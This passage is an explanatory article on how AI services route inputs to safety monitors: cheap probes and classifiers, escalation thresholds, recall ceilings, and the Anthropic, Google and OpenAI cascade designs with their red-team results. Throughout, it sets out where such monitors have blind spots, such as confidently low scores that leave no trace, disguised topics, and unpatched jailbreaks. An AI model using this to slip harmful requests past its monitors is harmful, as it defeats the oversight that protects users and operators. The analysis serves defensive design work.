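# When a dispatcher model decides which safeguard an input ever reaches

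## What is a dispatcher, and how does its mistake differ from a safeguard's?

A dispatcher is the part of an AI system that decides which safeguard, model or human reviewer handles an input. A safeguard is any component meant to prevent harm, such as a monitor that flags dangerous conversations, a model that refuses dangerous requests, or a person who approves the system's proposed actions. Companies that serve large language models usually have several safeguards and rarely apply all of them to every input, so they need a dispatcher to choose among them. The dispatcher is often a small machine-learning model, which makes mistakes of its own.

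A chat service might have a large model, a small model and a monitor, a separate language model that labels requests harmful or harmless. A user has inherited a shed full of old pool and garden chemicals and asks which of them to keep apart. Before either model starts on a reply, a small classifier estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.12. The operator sends requests to the monitor only if they reach a threshold of 0.30, so this one goes straight to the large model, which answers it without the monitor running. If the score had been 0.45, the request would have gone to the monitor first. The large model would still have answered if the monitor had labelled the request harmless, but a harmful label would have sent it to the small model, which is worse at chemistry.

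The classifier is the dispatcher in this story. It serves the owner of the shed well, but it would also give a score of 0.12 to the same question, in the same words, from someone who wanted to make a toxic gas.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the service receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them harmful, and the dispatcher sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Sent to the monitor | Not sent | Total |
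|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 910 | 8,990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a check catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is its false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 90 of 1,000, or 9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the check flags, here 910 of 9,900, or about 9.2%. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the same 910 mistakes but use different totals, so when nearly all traffic is harmless, a check can have a low false positive rate and poor precision. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that a stage passes on to a stronger check, here 10%. The unescalated pool is the 9,000 requests that never reach the monitor, including 10 harmful ones.

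A precision of 9% can be acceptable for a dispatcher, because the monitor re-examines the 1,000 flagged requests and can clear the 910 harmless ones. It would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 10 harmful requests the dispatcher missed, but it would also send more harmless ones to the monitor. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in a pipeline that escalates whatever scores close to the threshold, where a wider margin misses less but takes more compute.

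### Why not check everything?

Some services run the same checks on nearly all traffic. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Foundry describes filters that process both the user's prompt and the model's reply. But the filters do not cover audio models such as Whisper, so whether they run depends on which model the developer chooses.

The usual objection to monitoring every interaction is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that doing so with a comparably capable language model could double the bill. A dispatcher can reduce this cost by sending only some inputs to the monitor. If the dispatcher costs *a* per input, the monitor costs *b*, and the escalation rate is *e*, the average cost per input is *a* + *e* × *b*. With an escalation rate of 10% and a dispatcher at a hundredth of the monitor's price, the service spends 11% of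 what universal monitoring would cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this tends to work because most inputs in most workloads are routine, and a light model can settle them confidently. According to the guide, the arrangement depends on calibration, meaning that a score of 0.3 should correspond to a real chance of about 30%.

Checks can also delay replies and lead to refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system that screened prompts and replies added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. When the strongest check is a person, the scarce resource is that person's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted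 93% of these prompts, and that people stop looking closely when they approve prompts that often.

### Four forms

The most common form of dispatch is screening that escalates some inputs to a stronger check. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes two parts: a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, and a more expensive expert that reads the text itself. Both return a safety score, and a rule decides when the expert's score replaces the probe's. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system passes inputs that score at or below the lower threshold, flags those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a verdict. They report that such a combination had a lower test loss than the language model alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost. Other designs, including Anthropic's, send everything above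 a single threshold to the stronger check.

A dispatcher can also choose between guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired a guard model of 1 billion parameters with one of 8 billion. On the paper's main test set, the small model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. An ideal dispatcher, which used the large model only when it was right and the small one was wrong, would score 0.81 and use the large model on 5.27% of examples. The combination beats the large model alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. That score of 0.81 is an upper limit, since a real dispatcher doesn't have the correct labels in advance.

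In fallback, a different and usually less capable model answers a flagged request, as happens with some requests to recent Claude models.

The fourth form belongs to agents, systems that act by running commands and calling tools. An orchestrating program decides which of those actions are reviewed. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, while shell commands and web fetches generally go to a classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement from Anthropic, says the mode routes "each tool call" through the classifier. According to the engineering account, which is more exact, most actions never reach it. The dispatcher here is largely a list of rules and involves no learning.

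A single product can combine these forms, as the chat service with the shed does. The word "router" also has a meaning unrelated to choosing a safeguard. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each token, or fragment of text, to some of the network's internal blocks.

### From face detection to language models

The design is older than language models. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a fast way to find faces in images. A detector has to test tens of thousands of small windows per image, and almost none of them contains a face. Viola and Jones therefore used a cascade, a sequence of stages in which a quick check decides which windows reach the next check, which takes more computation. If any stage rejected a window, the detector stopped processing it. The finished detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features,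 which were simple comparisons of brightness between neighbouring rectangles, but it computed an average of only ten features per window on a test set of 75 million windows.

Viola and Jones called the filter's false negative rate the "key measure" of the approach, because a face that the filter discards never reaches the later stages. A first stage with just two features could pass every face in their validation set, but it also passed 40% of the windows without one. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, points out that the standard training algorithm minimises total error and so is poorly suited to training such a filter. Viola and Jones altered it to penalise a missed face more than a false alarm throughout training. At a 91% detection rate, the resulting cascade produced half as many false positives as the standard one.

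Large price differences between language models led researchers to apply the idea to them. In March 2023, input to OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens, about 150 times the price for the much smaller GPT-J. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced a cascade that called a cheap model first, scored its answer with a small classifier, and tried the next model if the score was too low. For a task on financial headlines, the system learned to accept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96, otherwise to try a second model with a threshold of 0.37, and to call GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. Compared with using GPT-4 alone, this cut costs by 80% and raised accuracy by 1.5%. The paper's largest reported saving at matched performance is 98%.

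A cascade of this sort gets the cheaper model's answer before deciding whether to call another model. A router is a dispatcher trained to choose between two or more models before any of them answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) draws the same distinction. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Their router estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and calls the strong model if the estimate reaches a threshold. On public benchmarks, this cut costs by more than half without loss of quality.

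Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the general aim of such systems as maximising λ*Q* − *C*, where *Q* is the quality of the responses, *C* their cost, and λ the weight an operator puts on quality. The expression has no separate term for harm. That omission was reasonable while the worst outcome of a bad choice was a mediocre answer, since the user could notice it and ask again. Face detectors in 2001 also didn't have to deal with people disguising faces as walls. A dispatcher that allocates safeguards inherits the methods of these systems, but its mistakes can lead to harm, and people may disguise their inputs to cause those mistakes.

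### What a wrong route leaves behind

A monitor that labels a harmful request harmless has still examined it, and can leave a label, a score, and sometimes a written rationale for an auditor to review. Anthropic staff reviewed dangerous actions that the auto mode classifier had let through and found that in most of them it had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic therefore knows what is going wrong, although it has not found a prompt change that fixes it without unacceptable drawbacks.

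When a dispatcher sends a harmful request past the monitor, the monitor has no record of it. The only trace left is the dispatcher's own score, if the operator kept it, and a harmful request that scores 0.12 can't be told apart by score from a harmless one that also scores 0.12. In the table above, a random sample of 900 requests from the unescalated pool would contain one harmful request on average.

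The monitor's statistics would not reveal the problem either. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests a day, and the monitor catches 90% of those it receives. If the dispatcher's recall dropped from 90% to 50%, the monitor would receive 50 harmful requests a day instead of 90. It could still catch 90% of those, so its measured recall would stay the same while the number caught fell from 81 to 45. An operator might well assume that flags had fallen because fewer harmful requests were being sent.

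The opposite error, sending a harmless request to the monitor, is far milder. It wastes some money and time, but the monitor can correct it. This is why designers let a screening stage over-flag.

The blind spot is more complete with some forms of dispatcher than with others. When a dispatcher chooses between guard models, every input gets a verdict, but a wrong choice means a weaker one. When a dispatcher fails to trigger a fallback, the more capable model may still refuse by itself. Screening stages and orchestrators are more exposed because their default route may contain no further check. Anthropic drops users' broadest permission rules on entry to auto mode for this reason, because with them in place "the classifier never sees the commands most capable of causing damage." Misrouting means sending an input to a route other than the one the policy intends, so strictly, such a rule is not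 misrouting. The dispatcher would be following a faulty policy.

### When a check cannot run

Checks also break, such as when a server times out or a classifier returns output the surrounding program cannot parse. A system fails closed if it then blocks or holds the input, and fails open if it lets the input pass.

*HydroJEV* (2026), a screen for cyber-attacks and faults in water networks, has a dispatcher that fails closed. Its fast screen can settle a case only by judging it harmless, and a failed call to the screen never counts as a harmless verdict, so the case always goes to a slower reviewer. Claude Code has a similar rule for whole sessions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a session that should start in auto mode starts in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable, and the user then approves most actions. The evidence for single actions is weaker. In a personal blog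 post, *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, finisky reports that a timeout or an unreadable verdict counts as a block, and notes that an unstable classifier would therefore keep returning users to manual approval.

Failing closed can remove the savings a dispatcher is meant to provide. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) shows this with photographs of crops. On clean images, a light model reduced the expert model's work by 13–22%. When severe sensor faults degraded the light model's images, it was less certain and passed nearly everything to the expert. This removed the saving entirely and was safe only because the expert still received clean images. For the chat service, escalating all 10,000 requests would put ten times the normal load on the monitor, and an operator without that spare capacity would have to delay requests,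 refuse them, or fail open.

Neither rule helps when the dispatcher is confidently wrong. If it scores a harmful request at 0.12, it has still returned a valid score on time, so no error triggers the system to fail closed.

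## How do cheap screening stages decide what reaches a stronger check?

Whether a harmful request gets past a screening stage depends on what the first check measures and how its score determines where the request goes next. Published designs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ on both. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm and escalates inputs that score high. Google tested a design that escalates only the inputs its first stage cannot classify confidently. The first stage that OpenAI described in 2025 checked only whether the content was about biology, not whether it was harmful.

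### Anthropic: escalate what looks harmful

Constitutional Classifiers++ is meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe. As Claude reads a prompt and writes a reply, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. A logit of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

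The probe adds little computation because it uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the open model Gemma 3 27B, where a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

The probe scores every exchange, meaning the prompt together with as much of the reply as Claude has written so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system calls a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two logits:

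*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The probe therefore chooses the route and also supplies slightly over half of the final score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system stopped the reply whenever the final score was above zero. If the probe gave 1 and the classifier −2, the final score would be −0.35 and the reply would continue. If the probe gave 3 instead, the score would be 0.75 and the system would stop the reply. In the chat service with the shed, the monitor could clear anything the dispatcher sent it. Here, when the probe's logit is above zero, the classifier can clear the exchange only if its own logit is at least 1.22 times as far below zero.

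Anthropic kept the probe in the final score because it and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes. On exchanges collected from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second, smaller text classifier's scores did. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation.

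Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training labels that paragraph "harmful" once and "harmless" once, which pushes the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's logit at that token, and scale the weights to add up to one. If the logits at three tokens in a harmful exchange were −4, −4 and 2, the third would receive 99.5% of the weight, so the probe could score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The same rule gives a large weight to a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

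The training also averages logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Both changes mattered, since a probe trained without either missed the most attacks in tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people a developer asks to attack its system). The best probe used every layer of the model and missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is one reason to follow it with a second check.

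### What the cascade saved, and how well it held

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment, scoring production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

The paper compares this design with three earlier ones. The oldest used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Anthropic then tried one large classifier that read the whole exchange, and after that a cascade whose first stage was a smaller language model instead of a probe.

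| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

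The reported saving of roughly 40-fold is relative to the single exchange classifier. Relative to the oldest system, it is about 29-fold. A factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier rather than from sending fewer exchanges to the stronger check.

The first stage's compute matters a great deal because that stage runs on every exchange. In the first cascade, the small language model used about a third as much compute as the classifier behind it and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the formula *a* + *e* × *b* gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The probe reduced the first stage's compute almost to nothing and cut escalation to 5.5%, which brought the average down to about 0.055. This is the eightfold saving over the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues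 report.

The refusal figures are less impressive than the paper's headline comparison makes them look. The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But Anthropic's later version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the new one.

The robustness result needs even more caution because it rests on a single finding. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours of work. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack answered more than five of eight test questions on these weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. If the new system had been exactly as vulnerable as the first cascade, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 such findings on average, and one or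 none almost half the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions after testing the two older systems, and the four systems did not all protect the same Claude model. The results are consistent with the cheaper system being about as strong as the previous ones, but they are too few to establish that it is stronger.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the new system, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants hadn't found one for the first cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the programme therefore didn't guarantee that a more determined group would fail to find one.

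Cunningham and colleagues report robustness for the cascade as a whole. They don't say whether the successful attack stayed below the probe's threshold or reached the second-stage classifier and passed. An operator would need to lower the threshold to fix the first problem and improve the classifier to fix the second. During development, they also found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through even if the classifier were perfect.

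### Google: escalate only the uncertain middle

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber-attacks. These are hard for a first stage to screen because a request to break into a system can closely resemble a legitimate question about defending one, and both look somewhat like ordinary programming, which is far more common. Their probe reads only the user's input, not the model's reply.

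The probe alone decides inputs with low or high scores, and a language model judges only those that score between a lower threshold, τ₁, and an upper one, τ₂. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, an input that scored 0.5 would go to the language model, but one that scored 0.95 would not. Anthropic's rule would send both inputs to the classifier. Google's version saves money on high-scoring inputs, but it flags some harmless ones without a second check.

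The system uses the language model only some of the time because the model isn't better at everything. The table compares the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, used alone, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

| Test inputs | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
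| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks written by an automated red-teamer | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short harmful requests, while the multi-turn and very long prompts are partly or wholly synthetic. Every test set also contained a different kind of data from that used for training and for choosing thresholds. For instance, the ordinary test inputs were all about coding, while none of the harmless validation inputs were. This makes the test harder than usual and probably closer to conditions after release, when users send kinds of input the designers didn't collect.

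Older probes that average their scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A simple probe of this kind missed 99% of such requests. The selected probe scores short stretches of the text and keeps the highest score, which cut the misses to 3%. But with this method, each additional stretch of harmless text is another chance of a false alarm. Another design in the paper missed none of the harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

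### Choosing the two thresholds

To choose the thresholds, an operator has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question a weight of 2. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily because attacks are rare.

They also ran the comparison with the weight for a missed attack reduced from 5 to 1. The same type of probe then flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.7% of short harmful requests instead of 8.6%. It also missed 69.6% of the automated red-teamer's attacks, up from 42.5%. So a dispatcher's recall depends partly on a policy choice about how heavily to weight missed attacks, as well as on how well the probe can tell harmful text from harmless text.

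Once the weights are set, the method for finding the thresholds starts with the language model judging every input. It sorts the inputs by probe score and calculates how the weighted error would change if the probe alone dismissed the lowest-scoring input, saving one call to the language model. The error may rise, but it may also fall if the language model would have been wrong. The method does the same calculation for letting the probe alone flag the highest-scoring input. Decisions at one end don't affect errors at the other, so the method can treat the two ends separately and then combine the steps, always taking the ones that add the least error per call saved. This produces a curve showing the lowest error for each number of language model calls.

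Some points on that curve require the system to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds, but the point with the lowest error never does. Kramár and colleagues regard this as fortunate, because a persistent attacker could exploit the randomness.

The cascade's roughly fiftyfold saving over Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and its slightly lower error, come from the lowest point on this curve. Sending more inputs to Flash beyond this point increased the error. The small gain in accuracy is less well supported than the large saving, and it may not be real, because the error bars overlap for most points on the curve. The curve also plots test-data results for many thresholds, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

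The paper gives two figures for the share of inputs that go to the language model at this point, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all inputs cost the same, the reported cost of a fiftieth (2%) of the full amount would fit the lower figure better. But costs vary widely in this test because some harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. If the probe handled most of these long prompts without the language model, 8% of inputs could still account for only 2% of the cost.

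Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's error as a single weighted number, which doesn't show how many of the probe's misses the language model recovers. It can recover only those that score above τ₁. The multi-turn attacks that the probe missed would mostly reach the language model, which is better at that kind of input, if most of them scored just below the probe's usual cut-off, but not if they scored near zero. The paper acknowledges that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The research informed Google's deployment of cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, but the paper doesn't say that the two-threshold cascade is running there.

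### OpenAI: escalate a topic

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice create a biological threat, but chose to apply the safeguards it reserves for models that can. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), these included two tiers of automated monitoring on every user message, external tool call and final answer.

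The first tier was a fast classifier that decided whether content was about biology. If it was, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, compared the content with a list of categories. These ranged from help with biological weapons that has hardly any legitimate use to general scientific explanation. In the middle was detailed help with designing or modifying self-replicating agents, which might serve vaccine research as well as an attack. The model's choice of category determined whether the user could see the answer.

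OpenAI tested the two tiers on very different material:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to find | Biology among other content | Dangerous help among other biology |
| Test material | Prompts and replies resembling production traffic | An earlier monitor's misses, and borderline cases |
| Source of labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
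| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

OpenAI set the classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted the resulting precision. About a quarter of what the classifier escalated was not biology. These errors do little harm, because the reasoning model can recognise a recipe or a tax question and let it through. The escalation rate is biology's share of the traffic multiplied by recall over precision (0.960 / 0.737), or about 1.3 times that share. If 2% of messages concerned biology, the reasoning model would receive about 2.6% of all messages.

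The reasoning monitor scored worse than the classifier, but OpenAI chose the monitor's test cases for their difficulty and included successful attacks that the previous version had missed. The monitor would presumably do better on ordinary biology questions. Its precision matters more than the classifier's, though, because its false alarms block real answers. OpenAI accepts that the system will sometimes prevent safe uses.

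The recall of 0.960 means that the classifier recognised 96% of biology content, most of which would be harmless. It does not measure the share of dangerous requests that the classifier caught. That share would be above 96% if people asking for dangerous help state their topic plainly, but it could be far lower if they conceal it. Because the two recalls were measured on different kinds of material, multiplying them would not give the recall of the whole system.

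Tests of the complete system are more informative, though they cover early versions of ChatGPT agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on these versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI had given the institute unusual help, including the reasoning monitor's written reasoning and the text of the policy. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It warned that the design relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two tiers the attacks got past.

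Reasoning monitors are expensive to run on every input. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning classifier that anyone can download, OpenAI warns that such models can take a lot of time and computing power, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The reasoning model's main strength is that it can work directly from a written policy, so an operator can revise the policy without first collecting thousands of new examples.

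OpenAI carried the design over to later models. Its GPT-5 system card, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first tier in the same way. The range of dangers has since widened. In passages of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates both models at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". It also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the system card, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's layers of defence. The July 2025 figures describe an earlier system that monitored for only one kind of danger, so they don't show how well OpenAI's current monitors perform.

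### What each choice misses

A biology teacher who asks how manufacturers make flu vaccines would trigger OpenAI's first stage every time. Anthropic's probe should give the question a low score, and so should a probe of Google's type trained on biological harm. The topic filter therefore uses more compute on harmless questions from specialists, but it doesn't have to judge intent or how much a particular detail would help an attacker. OpenAI leaves those harder judgments to the slower model. Examples are also much easier to label by topic than by harm, which is presumably why synthetic labels were good enough for testing the classifier.

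Filtering by topic works best when the dangerous topic is rare. Biology is probably a small part of what people discuss with a chatbot, but programming is a larger part, so a topic filter for cyber-attacks that escalated everything about software might send a large share of the traffic to the more compute-intensive monitor. A filter that escalated only security questions would escalate less traffic, but it would have to draw the difficult line that Kramár and colleagues describe between attacks, defence and ordinary code. For a company whose models are now strongest in cybersecurity, the first stage may have to judge something closer to harm than to topic.

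Anthropic's probe screens for harm at the start, which lets the system guard against four kinds of weapon while escalating only 5.5% of traffic. The danger is that a harmful request reaches the stronger classifier only if the component that uses the least compute recognises it first. If a harmful biology request looks innocent to the probe, Anthropic's system won't escalate it, whereas a topic filter would. Lowering the probe's threshold would help. The classifier accounts for nearly all of the system's compute, so escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would roughly double the total, to about 7% of what the oldest system used. That increase would be manageable, but the classifier would also see many more harmless exchanges, and it would misjudge some of them and cause refusals.

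Google's rule uses the language model most efficiently, but it relies on the probe having low confidence when it is wrong. A probe can easily be wrong with high confidence, particularly on inputs unlike its training data. The rule then lets confident misses through and flags confident false alarms without consulting the language model. Anthropic's design also lets confident misses through, but it gives confident false alarms a second check. They can still survive that check because the probe's score is weighted heavily.

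A first stage can also look for how much is at stake. Kramár and colleagues cite *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) as one of several studies showing that probes can screen inputs for a more expensive language model. The Anthropic and Google probes concentrate on the most suspicious part of a text in a similar way. High stakes are a broader target than harmful intent. Someone asking what to do about an overdose is in a high-stakes conversation without meaning any harm, and an operator might want a stronger model or a person to see it. A high-stakes filter would presumably escalate fewer routine specialist questions than a topic filter, and more innocent emergencies than a misuse probe. It could still miss a dangerous request that reads like routine work.

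When the first stage runs also limits what it can catch. Google's cascade checks the input before Gemini answers. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring as Claude writes, so an exchange that looked harmless at first can still reach the classifier partway through the reply. Anthropic began reading the prompt and reply together because some attacks were hard to recognise in either part alone. After the change, it found less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, though that result rests on only two findings. OpenAI's monitors checked several points in each turn, including the final answer. OpenAI acknowledged that users could in some circumstances briefly see forbidden biological content in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its visible steps, even when the monitor later blocked the answer.

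## How much can later safeguards catch if the first stage misses?

The second stage of a cascade never receives the harmful requests that the first stage misses. This limits what the whole system can catch, however good the second stage is.

### The recall ceiling

The chat service's dispatcher sends 90 of the day's 100 harmful requests to the monitor. If the monitor recognises 90% of those, the service stops 81. A perfect monitor would stop 90.

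A serial system flags a harmful input only if both stages flag it, so

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

where *R* is the recall of the whole system, *r*₁ is the recall of the first stage, and *r*₂ is the share of the escalated harmful inputs that the second stage catches. Since *r*₂ can't be more than 1, *R* can't be more than *r*₁. Each further stage lowers the total again. If ten stages in a row each recognised 99% of the harmful inputs they received, the system would catch only about 90%.

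The rule needs a small change for Google's two-threshold design, because the probe there flags high-scoring inputs without sending them to the language model. Suppose that of 100 attacks, 60 score above the upper threshold, 25 fall between the two and 15 score below the lower one. If the language model recognises 20 of the middle 25, the system catches 80. The most it could catch is 85, and only the lower threshold determines that maximum.

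Checking the same conversation several times can increase the share of harmful exchanges that reach later safeguards. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent checked user messages, tool calls and final answers, so the topic classifier had several chances to escalate a harmful exchange. If it had a 70% chance of doing so at each of two points, and the results were independent, it would escalate 91% of harmful exchanges at least once. The results are probably related, though, since a disguise that hides the topic of a question may also hide the topic of the answer.

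OpenAI writes that an attacker would have to "bypass our model refusal behavior and all layers of system protection." The model's own refusals are a separate obstacle, but the second monitoring tier depends on the first. The reasoning monitor examines only content that the topic classifier judges to be related to biology, so an attacker who gets past the classifier also gets past the monitor.

### False alarms, and running the checks in parallel

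The same multiplication lowers the false positive rate, which benefits the operator. The chat service's dispatcher sends 910 of 9,900 harmless requests to the monitor. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of those, the service refuses about nine of the 9,900, or 0.09%.

The alternative is to run both checks on every request and refuse if either one flags it. The table compares the options, assuming the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, regardless of how the dispatcher classified them.

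| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Monitor calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone, on everything | 90 | 99 | 10,000 |
| Dispatcher, then monitor | 81 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Both on everything, either can refuse | 99 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The parallel arrangement stops nearly every harmful request, but it refuses about a tenth of the harmless ones because the dispatcher's threshold was not designed for refusing requests. An operator could also run both checks on every request and refuse only when both flag it. The serial arrangement gives the same results with a tenth of the monitor calls, which is the basic argument for putting checks in series.

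The table is a little unfair to the serial system, because an operator who has cut false alarms from 99 to nine can lower the monitor's threshold and recover some of the lost recall, up to the ceiling of 90. Comparisons are therefore more informative when every system has the same false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On their collection of attacks, a cascade that called the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score was high, and then averaged the two scores, let fewer attacks through than the Haiku classifier running on everything, and used about a hundredth of the compute. This shows that a cascade can outperform its second stage when the first stage escalates nearly all attacks and its score also improves the final decision. The ceiling still applies, since it depends on how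 many attacks the probe escalates.

The assumption that the two stages make unrelated mistakes can be badly wrong. Anthropic's single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic. For the first cascade, the company tuned the second stage to the same refusal rate on WildChat and sent it only about 10% of traffic. If the first stage had chosen that 10% independently of what the second would flag, refusals should have fallen to about 0.004%. The actual rate was 0.036%. This is a rough comparison, because the two systems used different classifiers and some of the refused exchanges may have been real attacks. But it suggests that a small classifier usually flags the same exchanges a large one would.

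A model's own training to refuse works in parallel with its monitors, since it applies whichever route the dispatcher chooses. OpenAI tested the model without its monitors on difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and it replied safely to 87.9% of them. If a pair of monitors caught 80% of the same prompts, and their misses were unrelated to the model's, 2.4% would get past both the model and the monitors. That would rise to 12.1% if the monitors missed every prompt that the model answered unsafely.

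### Combining 0.960 and 0.838

OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for its topic classifier and 0.838 for its reasoning monitor. If both were tested on the same 1,000 harmful inputs and those figures held, the classifier would miss 40 and the monitor 162. In series, an input gets through if either stage misses it, so the total that gets through depends on how many inputs both miss.

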